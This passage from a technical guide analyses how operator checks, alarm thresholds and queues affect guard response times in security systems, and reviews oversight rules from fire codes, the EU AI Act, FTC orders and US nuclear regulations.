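SD is the standard deviation, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into the share of a bell curve that lies below it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a burglar at the side door needs another 300 seconds on average to take a computer from the server room and leave, with a standard deviation of 90. Guards need 210 seconds on average to arrive, with a standard deviation of 63. The guards' average margin is 90 seconds, with a standard deviation of √(90² + 63²), or about 110 seconds. The average margin is therefore 0.82 standard deviations above zero, which gives the guards a 79% chance of arriving in time.

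If the operator takes 45 seconds to check the alarm before sending anyone, the margin halves and the chance that responders arrive in time drops to 66%. With a detection probability of 0.95 and a communication probability of 0.9, the probability of interruption falls from 0.68 to 0.56.

| Length of the check | Chance that the guards arrive in time |
|---|---|
| No check | 79% |
| 15 seconds | 75% |
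| 45 seconds | 66% |
| 90 seconds | 50% |
| 3 minutes | 21% |

The same check can cost far more or nothing at all, depending on where the alarm comes from. In Sasser's example of a nuclear site, a saboteur who sets off the camera between the fence and the building still needs 7.6 minutes to reach the target. One who sets off the sensor on the outer door needs 3.6 minutes. Suppose the guards need three minutes. A one-minute check of the camera alarm makes practically no difference, because the guards still arrive with more than three minutes to spare. A one-minute check of the door alarm cuts their chance of arriving in time from about 95% to 13%. A designer who wants operators to have time to think should therefore try to detect intruders further out. (In that example the camera had only a 30% chance of detecting the saboteur, so the site depended heavily on the door.)

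These results are only as reliable as the times used to calculate them. Bennett cautioned that the method's usefulness depends on identifying the important routes an intruder could take and getting realistic data for them. Sasser also assumed that responders who arrived could at least delay the intruder until more help came, which a lone guard facing three burglars might not be able to do.

### When the check is worth it

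EASI accounts for how a check's delay lowers the chance of interrupting a burglary, but not for the wasted trips the check prevents, because false alarms do not appear in the formula. The landlord from earlier had 19 real alarms a year and 100 false ones. If guards responded to all of them, a 45-second check would mean about 2.6 fewer interrupted burglaries a year. An operator who always judged correctly would save the guards 100 wasted trips a year.

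Suppose interrupting a burglary saves $10,000. Skipping the check is then worth about $25,600 a year, or $256 for each false alarm. If a wasted guard visit costs $50, the landlord should send the guards immediately. A wasted police visit could cost much more than $256 if officers point guns at a cleaner, so the landlord should check before calling the police.

The general rule, if a check would catch every false alarm, is to act without one when:

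harm from the delay ÷ harm from a wrong action > (1 − p) ÷ p

Here p is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real. At the landlord's rate of 16%, skipping the check is justified only if delay is about five times as harmful as a wrong action. If only 1% of alarms are real, delay has to be 99 times as harmful.

This inequality partly supports both sides of the argument. A delay during a shooting can lead to several deaths, and no plausible number of wasted guard visits outweighs that. But gun alerts at a school could easily have a positive predictive value below 1%, and each false alert might bring armed officers into a corridor full of children. Nobody has good figures for how often that ends in injury, so the calculation can't settle whether software should make that decision alone. But it suggests that designers should first try to make the check faster or the immediate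 action less dangerous.

### Starting part of the response

Most responses consist of several actions, and only some of them need approval. Suppose the software locks an inner door as soon as the side door alarm goes off, and the lock delays the burglar by 60 seconds. Even if the operator takes 45 seconds to check the alarm, the guards now have an 83% chance of arriving in time, higher than with no check and no lock. If the alarm was false, the lock delays a cleaner for a minute until the operator releases it.

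Sasser found a much larger effect at the nuclear site, where the guards needed four minutes and the probability of interruption was only 0.35. A barrier triggered by the outer door's alarm could keep the saboteur in the hallway for 2 to 2.5 minutes instead of half a minute, which would raise the probability to about 0.9. The gain is large because, without the barrier, the guards would arrive just too late.

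Another option is to send the responders immediately but make them wait for confirmation before they go in. The operator then assesses the alarm while they travel. In the office example, a check that takes less than the guards' 210-second journey adds no delay. This works well for the building's own guards but less well for police, who make their own decisions once they arrive and may have heard only "intruder" on the way.

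Mobile cameras allow a similar division of work. Route Fifty's *Robots guard nuclear test site* (2010) describes robots that patrolled the Nevada nuclear test site, driving random routes on their own and needing a person only when they came across an intruder or something suspicious. The operator could then talk to the intruder through a loudspeaker. Similarly, software could fly a drone to the side door, and a person could decide what to say.

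### What if nobody is watching?

If a system calls the police unless the operator vetoes the call within thirty seconds, the operator's silence may not mean agreement. The operator could be dealing with a queue of other alarms or be away from the desk.

Suppose the operator is at the desk 90% of the time, gets to an alarm within thirty seconds 80% of the time when there, and judges 90% of those alarms correctly. The operator then gives a correct and timely answer to about 65% of alarms. With a veto, about 35 of the landlord's 100 false alarms would still bring the police. If the call needed approval instead, the operator would fail to approve it in time for about 7 of the 19 real alarms. The operator is equally attentive in both cases, so the designer's choice only affects who is harmed by the lapses.

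Fire alarm engineers have a better arrangement, the "positive alarm sequence". Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *An overview of fire alarm notification strategies* explains how it works under NFPA 72, the US fire alarm code. When a detector goes off, trained staff have 15 seconds to acknowledge the signal before the alarm sounds throughout the building. Once they acknowledge it, they have up to 180 seconds to investigate and reset the system. The alarm sounds if they do not reset it in time or if a second detector goes off.

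The acknowledgement checks that someone is there before the system allows a delay. The code also describes a "presignal" arrangement, in which the alarm sounds only in a staffed room until a person triggers it in the rest of the building. This arrangement has no safeguard if nobody is in the room.

A security system can use the same sequence, but it needs a different default for when nobody responds. Sounding the fire alarm is a sensible default because an unnecessary evacuation is only a nuisance. If nobody responds to an alarm for a forced door in an empty office, the system should alert a second operator or a supervisor and send the guard to the door. Calling the police automatically makes sense only where delay is more dangerous than a mistaken visit. The rule about a second detector also works well for security systems, since movement outside the server room is a good reason to end the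 waiting time early.

An acknowledgement proves that somebody pressed a button, but not that they looked at the video. Consulting-Specifying Engineer also warns against combining several features that each add a delay. In a security system, the detector's waiting period, a remote analyst's review and the operator's veto could each seem short but together take more time than the guards have.

### Limits that no security command may override

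Fire and workplace safety rules set some limits that neither software nor an operator can waive, and the most important is that people must be able to leave freely. Under US workplace rule 29 CFR 1910.36(d), which OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes* summarises, employees must be able to open an exit door from the inside at all times without keys, tools or special knowledge. The door must have no device that could restrict emergency use if the device fails. The only exception is for mental, penal and correctional facilities, where supervisors must be on duty continuously and the employer must have a plan for getting people out. Article 14(2)(f) of the UK's *The Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005* similarly forbids fastening an emergency door in a way that prevents people from opening it "easily and immediately".

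The example rule for the office building locked the stairwell door from the corridor side. On the ground floor that can be acceptable, because people coming down the stairs can still push the door open and leave. On the third floor, the same command would keep people in the corridor from reaching the stairs they need to get out. A designer who copies a locking rule from one floor to another has to check which way people go through the door to escape.

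Lockdown plans run into the same limit. The UK's statutory guidance defines lockdown as securing premises to prevent people "entering or leaving". In *Martyn's Law awaited statutory guidance now published* (2026), the law firm Bevan Brittan expects that premises will have to comply with the new Act by spring 2027. CPNI distinguishes two-way lockdown, in which nobody can open the doors from either side, from one-way lockdown, which stops people entering but lets them leave. It often favours one-way lockdown because this keeps escape routes available and makes it easier to comply with fire law, but somebody running out may let the attacker in.

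Release on a fire alarm is more complicated than "all doors unlock". iDigHardware's *Decoded fire protection system requirements for special locking arrangements* (2026) goes through the 2024 International Building Code, a model code that US states and cities adopt with their own changes:

| Door | What the 2024 code requires |
|---|---|
| Card reader outside, ordinary handle inside (1010.2.9) | Free exit at all times; generally no connection to the fire alarm |
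| Electric lock that a sensor releases for people leaving (1010.2.11) | Unlocks on a fire alarm and stays unlocked until somebody resets the alarm; also unlocks on power loss or when somebody presses a release button |
| Stairway door locked on the stair side (1010.2.6) | Unlocks on a fire alarm, on power loss or on a signal from the fire command centre or main entrance |
| Delayed exit (1010.2.12) | Opens 15 seconds after somebody tries to leave, or 30 with official approval; the delay ends at once if sprinklers or fire detectors activate or the power fails |
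| Lift lobby with no direct access to an exit (1010.2.14) | May stay locked in normal use; unlocks on a fire alarm unless somebody set it off at a manual call point |

The last row addresses the trick from the previous section, in which a burglar sets off the fire alarm to open a door. These lobby doors open when smoke is detected, but not when someone pulls a manual call point. To qualify for this exception, the building needs sprinklers and a fire alarm, and the lobby needs smoke detection and a two-way communication system. The exception doesn't apply to other doors.

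A stairway fire door must also stay latched when it is unlocked, so that it still holds back smoke and flames.

When the power fails, a fail-safe lock unlocks the entry side of a door, while a fail-secure lock keeps it locked. Both usually allow people to leave, according to iDigHardware's *Crash Course in Codes* (2022), but CPNI warns that fail-secure locks can trap people. The risk depends on how the door opens from the inside. A mechanical handle or push bar works without electricity, while an exit button or card reader may not. The side door could have a fail-secure lock with a mechanical handle inside, so that a burglar cannot get in by cutting the power. A magnetic lock holds only while it has power, so it is always fail-safe.

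UK practice also covers faults in the fire alarm itself. British Standard BS 7273-4 sets three categories of door release, and *Door Release Mechanisms* (2025), from the Northern Ireland Fire and Rescue Service, explains where each belongs. In the strictest category, electronic locks release on any fault that could prevent them from releasing in a fire. This category normally applies to escape doors in schools, shops and other public buildings. Offices with trained staff can use any of the three.

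But releasing doors on every fault is not always safest. In a home for people with dementia, an engineer who takes down a smoke detector for maintenance could unlock the doors and let residents wander out alone. NIFRS accepts that a less sensitive category may be necessary there, after a risk assessment that involves care staff. It also recognises that airports may need special arrangements for doors between public and secure areas.

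Where they can, designers should enforce these limits outside the security software. For locked hospital units, the building code requires a staff switch that cuts the power to the lock directly. A fire alarm relay wired the same way releases a fail-safe lock regardless of any command from a rule, an agent or an operator. However, somebody may set off the fire alarm during an attack and unlock the doors that are keeping the attacker out. CPNI leaves each site to plan for this and advises consulting the local fire service.

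### Who authorises force

The most detailed approval rules are for remotely operated guns at nuclear sites. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Safety Functions and Other Features of Remotely Operated Weapon Systems (ROWS)* (2008) states that these weapons "must not fire except upon command of a human operator". It is a voluntary design standard that also covers stun guns.

The operator must give three separate commands to enable, arm and fire the weapon. At least one must travel through its own hard-wired circuit, which interrupts power close to the trigger. According to the standard, the chance of all three failing at once is below one in a million. That figure depends on the commands being independent, which they would not be if all three buttons ran through the same faulty program.

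Software may do some of the aiming. If a sensor swings the gun towards a movement without the operator's approval, the safeties must be on. The operator can fire at only one target at a time and has to decide on each one individually, even when the system has lined up several in sequence. If the power or the communication link fails, the weapon goes into a safe state and stays there when the connection returns. The safeties also engage when control passes from one operator station to another.

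Under the standard, requiring two people to enable the weapon is optional. Y-12 in Tennessee was the first site in the US nuclear weapons complex to deploy such a system, and two people have to operate it there, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Remotely controlled guns guarding Y-12 high-security sites*. A security officer in a control room aims and fires using cameras and other sensors.

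These precautions mainly guard against accidental firing. An operator who mistakes a maintenance worker for an attacker can still give all three commands correctly. Steve Scott, a manager at Sandia, argued that operators make better decisions about when to shoot because they are out of the line of fire and under less stress. That is plausible, but Scott's laboratory helped to develop the system, and the article gives no measurements of how often operators chose the wrong target.

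## Meeting the legal requirements for human oversight

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal requirements for human oversight. It lists what a person overseeing a "high-risk" AI system must be able to do. Software that identifies a burglar by face is high-risk under the Act, but software that detects guns generally is not, even though its mistakes can bring armed police into a school. The United States has no equivalent federal law, and its closest rules come from orders against individual companies and the regulation of nuclear power plants.

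### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. If the landlord buys face recognition for the side door camera, the vendor is the provider and the landlord is the deployer. The main article on oversight applies to the provider, who must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* (text as amended to July 2026) allows the provider to build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

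Article 14(4) lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the last column are not part of the law.

| Paragraph | What the operator must be able to do | At the side door |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Knows that matches are less reliable at night |
| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | Knows that a name on the screen can make a poor match look convincing |
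| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knows that a score of 0.9 is not a 90% chance of having the right person |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Dismisses the match and unlocks a door that the software locked because of it |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar | Stops the software without trapping anybody |

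For an armed police visit, which nobody can undo, the operator's chance to override the software has to come before the call.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every action. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) classifies the oversight that Article 14 requires as a form of human on the loop. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" and so seems to call for a person in the loop. But an operator who approves every police call without opening the video is in the loop and does not oversee the system effectively. An operator on the loop with a veto and enough time to use it may protect people better.

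The landlord, as deployer, has fewer duties. Article 26(2) requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes this as the only explicit oversight duty on deployers, apart from a general duty to monitor the system and suspend it when risks arise. The Act does not limit how many buildings one operator may watch. *Regulating AI Agents* also argues that Article 14(4) presupposes a kind of control that is hard to establish over AI agents. If an agent checks the card records and closes an alarm within seconds, the operator has very little time to interrupt it.

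### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by their face, voice or another bodily trait without their active involvement. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

If the software matches the person at the side door to a known burglar, an operator working alone can't act on that match. The operator can still send the guard because the door has been forced, but probably shouldn't tell the guard to expect that burglar until a second person has confirmed the match. Recital 73 of the Act, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the two people to come from different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator, so a colleague at a remote monitoring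 centre would count.

The exception to the two-person requirement covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A landlord or a shop cannot use it. Police face a separate ban on live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding abduction victims or preventing a terrorist attack.

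Article 14(5) does not specify whether the second reviewer may see the first reviewer's answer, which could affect how many errors the second check catches. A draft European standard on human oversight, published in Germany as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has one clause on keeping reviewers independent and another on using technical measures to prevent unreviewed identifications.

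### Which security systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one. The second is to have an intended use listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain both routes but are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the final version was due by the end of 2026.

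The table takes its examples from the European Commission's *Biometrics*, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* and the European Commission's draft guidance on law enforcement.

| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a burglary suspect from a private CCTV image | Yes | Remote biometric identification |
| Letting registered staff into an office by face scan | No | They take part knowingly to get in |
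| Checking faces at a stadium entrance against a list of banned people | No | People step up to the camera |
| Monitoring the mood of a concert crowd to decide where to send guards | Yes | Emotion recognition |
| Detecting guns or suspicious parcels | Not as biometrics or law enforcement | It detects objects |
| Detecting gunshots | Not as law enforcement | It detects sounds |
| Cameras, radar and drone control protecting the perimeter of energy infrastructure | Yes | They directly protect its physical integrity |
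| Robots on fixed patrols in a heating plant | No | They can only detect problems |

A gun detector is therefore generally not high-risk. Installing it in a school doesn't change this, because Annex III's education category covers matters such as admissions, grading and exam monitoring. Article 14 would not apply to a detector that mistook a student's bag of chips for a firearm, even if the mistake led to a frightening police response.

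The answer could be different at a power station, where a gun detector might be part of the perimeter protection. The Commission's examples are hard to reconcile here. It excludes the patrol robots because they can only detect, but a perimeter camera can't do much more. The answer could also change if the software infers emotions. The Commission counts police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" as emotion recognition. A detector that uses posture only to tell whether an object is a gun seems to fall outside that category, but adding an "aggression alert" would probably put it in that category.

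AI agents are harder to classify because Annex III also lists systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set their priorities. An agent that phones the police is probably not dispatching them. But vendors already recommend giving dispatchers a score for how far checks have confirmed an alarm, which comes close to setting a priority. The fixed rule for the side door falls outside the Act because software that only carries out rules written by people is not an AI system under it.

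### When the EU rules apply

As of December 2026, vendors do not yet have to comply with Article 14. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the start date as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU gave final approval in June 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the changes were in force by 29 July. The ban on live biometric identification by police has applied since February 2025.

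The delay was partly due to late technical standards. If a provider follows an officially published standard, its system is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports only one such standard for high-risk systems so far, on quality management. The draft standard on human oversight was open for public comment until 7 October. It has clauses on reaction times, overload and testing for automation bias, so a vendor designing a system now can see which subjects the final version is likely to cover.

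### Is it enough to know about automation bias?

Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable operators to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the provision does not directly require anyone to reduce the bias. A vendor might try to comply by displaying a reminder that a match may be wrong. An operator on a night shift could read the reminder, agree with it and still approve every match.

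Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act assigns this duty only to the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions. The landlord controls workload, training and the working environment, which also affect automation bias, but Article 26(2) doesn't mention the bias. Some providers can avoid the duty entirely, because Article 6(3) exempts certain Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, and providers assess that risk themselves. Operators may rely too heavily on exempt systems too.

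Laux and Ruschemeier themselves give the best reply, which is that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and the list of abilities exists to implement that requirement. A warning that makes no difference to operators does not make their oversight effective, so it should not be enough. They think Article 26(2) plausibly gives deployers a similar duty, to the extent that deployers control the causes of the bias. To provide the "necessary support", a landlord would then have to consider how many alarms each operator gets.

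This is a convincing reading of the text, but it would be difficult to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong approval rarely proves bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the records, including time stamps that might reveal inattention. If an operator had confirmed 200 matches in about two seconds each, the landlord would struggle to argue that anybody had checked them. The right answer may also be unknown, as in their example of whether a hiring decision was fair. This is less of a problem in security, where somebody can often find out whether the person at the door was a burglar or a cleaner.

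Concentrating on automation bias could also do harm. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may encourage operators to reject too many outputs, and they interpret the Act as treating a wrong rejection as less serious than a wrong acceptance. That ranking is reasonable for a face match that could get somebody arrested, but much less so for a door alarm, because an operator who wrongly dismisses one leaves a burglar in the building.

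Full compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act does not guarantee compliance with the GDPR. In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's highest court treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender's decision depended decisively on it, even if a person at the lender formally decided. By the same logic, a shop whose staff ban nearly everyone the software matches might be making automated decisions, even though an employee confirms each one.

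### Two orders from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has no general rule on overseeing security systems, but it brings cases against individual companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Its December 2023 complaint against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, describes in detail how oversight can fail in an ordinary shop.

From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to alert staff when a customer seemed to match a database of suspected shoplifters and other troublemakers. The complaint alleges thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. Over five days, one image in the database produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, including hundreds each in New York and Los Angeles. An employee who saw only one of those alerts had little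 chance of noticing the problem with that entry, which was obvious from the full set.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had relied on low-quality images and had not adequately trained staff about false matches. A later version let employees report a bad match, and company policy required them to do so, but Rite Aid did not make sure that they did. The settlement banned the company from using facial recognition for security for five years. For other automated biometric security systems, it required testing, safeguards and notice to the people affected, and Rite Aid had to stop using any system whose risks it could not control. (Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so the order now matters mainly as a guide to what the FTC considers unfair.)

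The FTC's November 2024 case against Evolv Technologies was about how the company advertised its walk-through scanners, which it promoted as able to detect weapons and ignore harmless items. According to the FTC, scanners in schools raised alarms at laptops and water bottles but missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student. The settlement forbids Evolv to misrepresent how well its products detect weapons or ignore harmless items, and it let certain schools cancel their contracts. It sets no requirements for the guards who work beside the scanners, but a school can point to it when asking any vendor for the tests behind an advertised detection rate.

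State law does not necessarily fill the gap. Georgia's 2025 school safety law, HB 268, requires public schools to have a panic alert system. Staff trigger these alerts themselves, so the requirement does not cover alerts from a gun detector.

### Two alarm stations at a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a nuclear power plant to have at least two alarm stations on site, each with a trained operator at all times (10 CFR 73.55(i)). Alarms and video must appear in both stations at once. Each alarm must indicate its type and location, and the system must signal its own failures. The operators may not have other duties that would interfere with assessing alarms, coordinating the response or calling for outside help.

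Under the NRC's rules, one operator may not change the status of a detection point, or deactivate a lock at an entrance to a protected area, without the knowledge and agreement of the operator in the other station. The EU requires a second person at a different step, before anyone acts on a face match. An office could borrow the NRC's idea of requiring two people to remove a layer of protection, by letting one operator send the guard but requiring two to silence the side door sensor for the night.

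The plant also has to assess every alarm and record its cause and outcome. This would make it hard to use even a very accurate classifier that hides probable nuisance alarms from operators, as Galiardi and colleagues proposed for other high-security sites.

These requirements date from 2009. A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to revise its reactor security rules, with final versions due by November 2026, so anyone applying them should check the current text.

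### What an inspector could ask for

The last column below contains suggestions, most of which go beyond what the rules prescribe. Some adapt questions from *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a checklist for hiring software that includes questions such as which design choices reduce automation bias and how overseers learn to interpret outputs. A school buying a gun detector could ask for much of the same evidence in its contract, even though Article 14 doesn't cover the detector.

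| Rule | System covered | What the person must be able to do | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | High-risk AI, such as face recognition on CCTV | Understand, interpret, override and stop it; stay aware of automation bias | Training material; tests with deliberately wrong matches; a demonstration of the stop function |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Remote biometric identification | Verify a match separately from a second person before anyone acts | Two names and time stamps for each match |
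| AI Act, Article 26(2) | High-risk AI in use | Oversee it with enough competence, training, authority and support | Staff rotas; alarms per operator; written authority to override |
| FTC order on Rite Aid | Rite Aid's biometric security systems | Recognise that a match may be wrong | Accuracy tests; reports of bad matches and what the company did about them |
| FTC order on Evolv | Evolv's weapon scanners | Nothing specified | Test results behind the advertised performance |
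| 10 CFR 73.55(i) | Nuclear power plants | Assess every alarm and start the response, without interfering duties | Staffing records; the cause and outcome of each alarm |

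## Setting alarm thresholds and working out the operators' load

An operator's workload depends largely on decisions other people made before the system started running, such as how many sensors to install, how sensitive to make them and how many sites one person should cover. A designer can estimate the number of alarms in advance and use it to work out how long a real one will wait for attention.

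### Predicting the number of alarms

The estimate uses the rates defined earlier:

alarms a year = (real threats × hit rate) + (harmless events × false alarm rate)

In this invented example, a school district uses a gun detector on its entrance cameras. About 5,500 pupils and staff walk past a camera once a day for 180 school days, which makes roughly a million observations a year. In ten of them, somebody has a real gun in view. The detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, so it finds 9 of the guns and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, is 9 ÷ 1,009, or 0.9%.

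The operator gets five or six alerts on a typical school day, and a real one about once every 20 school days. Ten visible guns a year would be a lot for a district of this size. If there were only one a year, the positive predictive value would be about 0.09%.

The next table shows the effect of moving the threshold without changing the detector. It assumes the equal-width bell curves from the first section, with a d′ of about 4.4.

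| Hit rate | Guns found | False alarms a year | Positive predictive value | Extra false alarms for each extra gun found, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 6 | 45% | |
| 80% | 8 | 210 | 3.7% | 70 |
| 90% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 800 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 3,200 | 0.3% | 4,400 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 20,400 | 0.05% | 43,000 |

The last column is the most useful for choosing a threshold, because detecting each additional gun adds far more false alarms than the one before. Accepting 800 more false alarms to detect one more gun is probably worthwhile if an analyst can dismiss each one after glancing at a picture, but probably not if each alert locks the classrooms. Real detectors may also perform worse at high hit rates than the table shows, as the airport screeners in Sterchi and colleagues' experiment did.

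An observation, here one person walking past one camera, has to mean the same thing in the vendor's test and at the site. A camera that runs at ten frames a second produces 864,000 frames a day, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would mean 864 wrong detections a day from that camera alone. A rule that waits for several frames to agree would merge or discard many of them, but the 0.1% figure isn't enough to work out how many. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor what counts as one observation in its false alarm rate.

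The safest way to estimate the false alarm rate is to run the detector on the site's own cameras for a few weeks without sending the alarms to anyone. A short trial can make the detector look more accurate than it is. If n observations produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. For example, if the district tries the detector for four school days and gets no false alarms in 20,000 observations, the true rate could still be 0.015%, or 150 false alarms a year.

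The timing of the trial also matters, especially outdoors. A US Department of Energy (DOE) standard on rating alarm systems, *Analysis and Evaluation of the Operability and Reliability of the Intrusion Detection* (2016), warns that an analyst who takes a baseline during a rainstorm will get a higher alarm frequency than the site normally has. This warning is right for judging the health of the sensors, but to plan staffing the designer also needs the rainstorm figure, because somebody has to handle those alarms too.

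### How long a real alarm waits

The district's thousand false alarms a year come to about 0.7 an hour if they all occur within an eight-hour school day. That would not keep anybody busy, but a remote monitoring centre combines the alarms from many customers, and an analyst who covers 58 such districts gets about 40 an hour.

Suppose the analyst, or any other operator, takes 45 seconds on average to assess an alarm. Forty alarms then take up half of each hour, which sounds comfortable. Alarms don't arrive at even intervals, however, and one that arrives while the operator is busy has to wait. For a single operator who takes alarms in order, queueing theory gives:

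average time from alarm to decision = average assessment time ÷ (1 − share of time spent assessing)

The formula assumes that alarms arrive at random and independently of each other, and that assessment times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones. At 40 alarms an hour, the average time from an alarm arriving to the end of its assessment is 45 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 90 seconds. At 80 an hour, the operator has no spare time and the queue grows without limit.

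These delays can be applied to the example of the burglar at the side door, where the guards had a 79% chance of arriving in time if nobody checked the alarm. The fourth column treats every alarm as taking the average time, as the earlier section did for checks. The last column accounts for the spread of delays that the same queue would produce.

| Alarms an hour | Share of time spent assessing | Average time to a decision | Chance that guards arrive in time, at the average delay | The same chance, allowing for varying delays |
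|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0% | 45 s | 66% | 65% |
| 40 | 50% | 90 s | 50% | 53% |
| 60 | 75% | 180 s | 21% | 37% |
| 70 | 88% | 360 s | 1% | 23% |

At 70 alarms an hour, the operator is still free an eighth of the time, and a break-in at such a moment gets prompt attention. Using only the average therefore makes a heavily loaded control room look even worse than it is. Both columns show that the last few alarms an hour cause most of the delay. Going from 60 to 70 alarms an hour adds a sixth to the workload but doubles the delay.

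A veto period becomes less effective at even lower alarm rates. At 40 alarms an hour, the operator would decide within thirty seconds for only about 28% of alarms, so the system would usually call the police before the operator had finished checking.

The threshold and the queue also affect each other. If the 58 districts all lowered their thresholds to raise the hit rate from 90% to 95%, the centre would get about 130 alarms an hour, more than one analyst could handle. Two analysts sharing the queue could keep up, but an alarm would take about 130 seconds on average, longer than it took one analyst before the change. A third analyst would bring the average down to about 54 seconds, but the centre would then need three times its original staff.

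Real alarms cluster more than random ones, because one gust of wind can set off sensors along a whole fence. An average of ten alarms an hour looks like a light load, but if fifty arrive at once, a single operator needs more than half an hour to clear them. If someone breaks in during bad weather, the alarm for it could be anywhere in that queue.

### What Sandia found when it added the operator

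Engineers usually leave out the queue of alarms waiting for an operator when they assess a security system. Bennett's EASI formula, for example, has no term for an operator who is busy. To measure how much difference this makes, Bandlow, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms*, added one to five operators to a Sandia model. The model places fences and sensors around a target, searches every route an attacker could take and scores each design by its worst route.

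Their imaginary site was 400 metres square, with three fences and 272 sensors. They assumed that a sensor with a 30% chance of detecting an intruder would raise about one alarm a day, and that a sensor with a 90% chance would raise about ten. The whole site would therefore raise between 272 and 2,720 alarms a day. An operator needed 45 seconds for each alarm, plus one second to switch from other work, and the guards needed 70 seconds to respond.

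In the model, alarms could queue and operators could lose trust in the system. The operator began on each alarm at once when there were up to 40 an hour, took an extra 10 seconds when there were between 40 and 80, and took an extra 20 seconds above 80. These delays make a queue worse because they slow the reaction to each alarm and leave less time for the others. An extra 10 seconds cuts the number of alarms one operator can handle from about 78 an hour to 64.

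With one operator, more sensitive sensors helped until alarms came in faster than the operator could clear them, and then the probability of interrupting the attacker fell to zero. Two operators kept up for longer, but at the highest sensitivity the loss of trust greatly reduced their chance of interrupting the attacker. With three or more, the queue made little difference and the delay from lost trust made none. Buying more sensitive sensors can therefore make a site with one or two operators less secure.

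Estimates that leave out operators are optimistic because they assume someone starts assessing every alarm immediately and always follows the training. In Bandlow and colleagues' model, the average alarm took longer to handle than the assessment itself took, even when there were few alarms.

They also compared two designs by cost. One had 324 sensors and cost $115 million over ten years with five operators. The other had 184 sensors and cost $67 million with three operators, because it left a working area near the fences uncovered to avoid nuisance alarms. If operators always judged alarms correctly, the cheaper design reached an 80% chance of interruption with just two operators. If they were right only 60% of the time, it could not reach 80% with any number of operators, while the larger design could do so with four, for $105 million. The best purchase therefore depended on the operators'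 accuracy, which few buyers measure before they choose sensors.

The researchers invented all of these inputs. They had no data from real operators, and they found that the published experiments on trust used tasks too different from watching alarms. Their figures show how an overload develops, but a site should not use 40 or 80 alarms an hour as safe limits. They also added the average wait to the guards' response time, so the falls they report at loads below total overload are probably too sharp, for the reason given above.

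In another respect their queue was gentler than the one in the table. They assumed that assessment times hardly vary, with a standard deviation of 10% of the mean. The average wait, excluding the assessment itself, is proportional to:

(C² + 1) ÷ 2

Here C is the standard deviation of the assessment time divided by its mean. In the table C is 1, so the factor is 1. In Bandlow and colleagues' model C is 0.1, which roughly halves the wait. At 70 alarms an hour, the average time to a decision would be about 204 seconds instead of 360. In practice C is probably closer to 1, because an operator can dismiss a fox in five seconds but may spend several minutes on a man with a ladder who could be a legitimate worker. A site can estimate its own C by timing a few hundred assessments.

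### Getting more out of the same operators

The length of a queue depends on how operators divide the work as well as on how many there are. If two operators each watch their own buildings and each get 40 alarms an hour, they clear an alarm an average of 90 seconds after it arrives. If they share a single list of 80 alarms an hour, the average drops to 60 seconds, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. However, each then has to know twice as many buildings.

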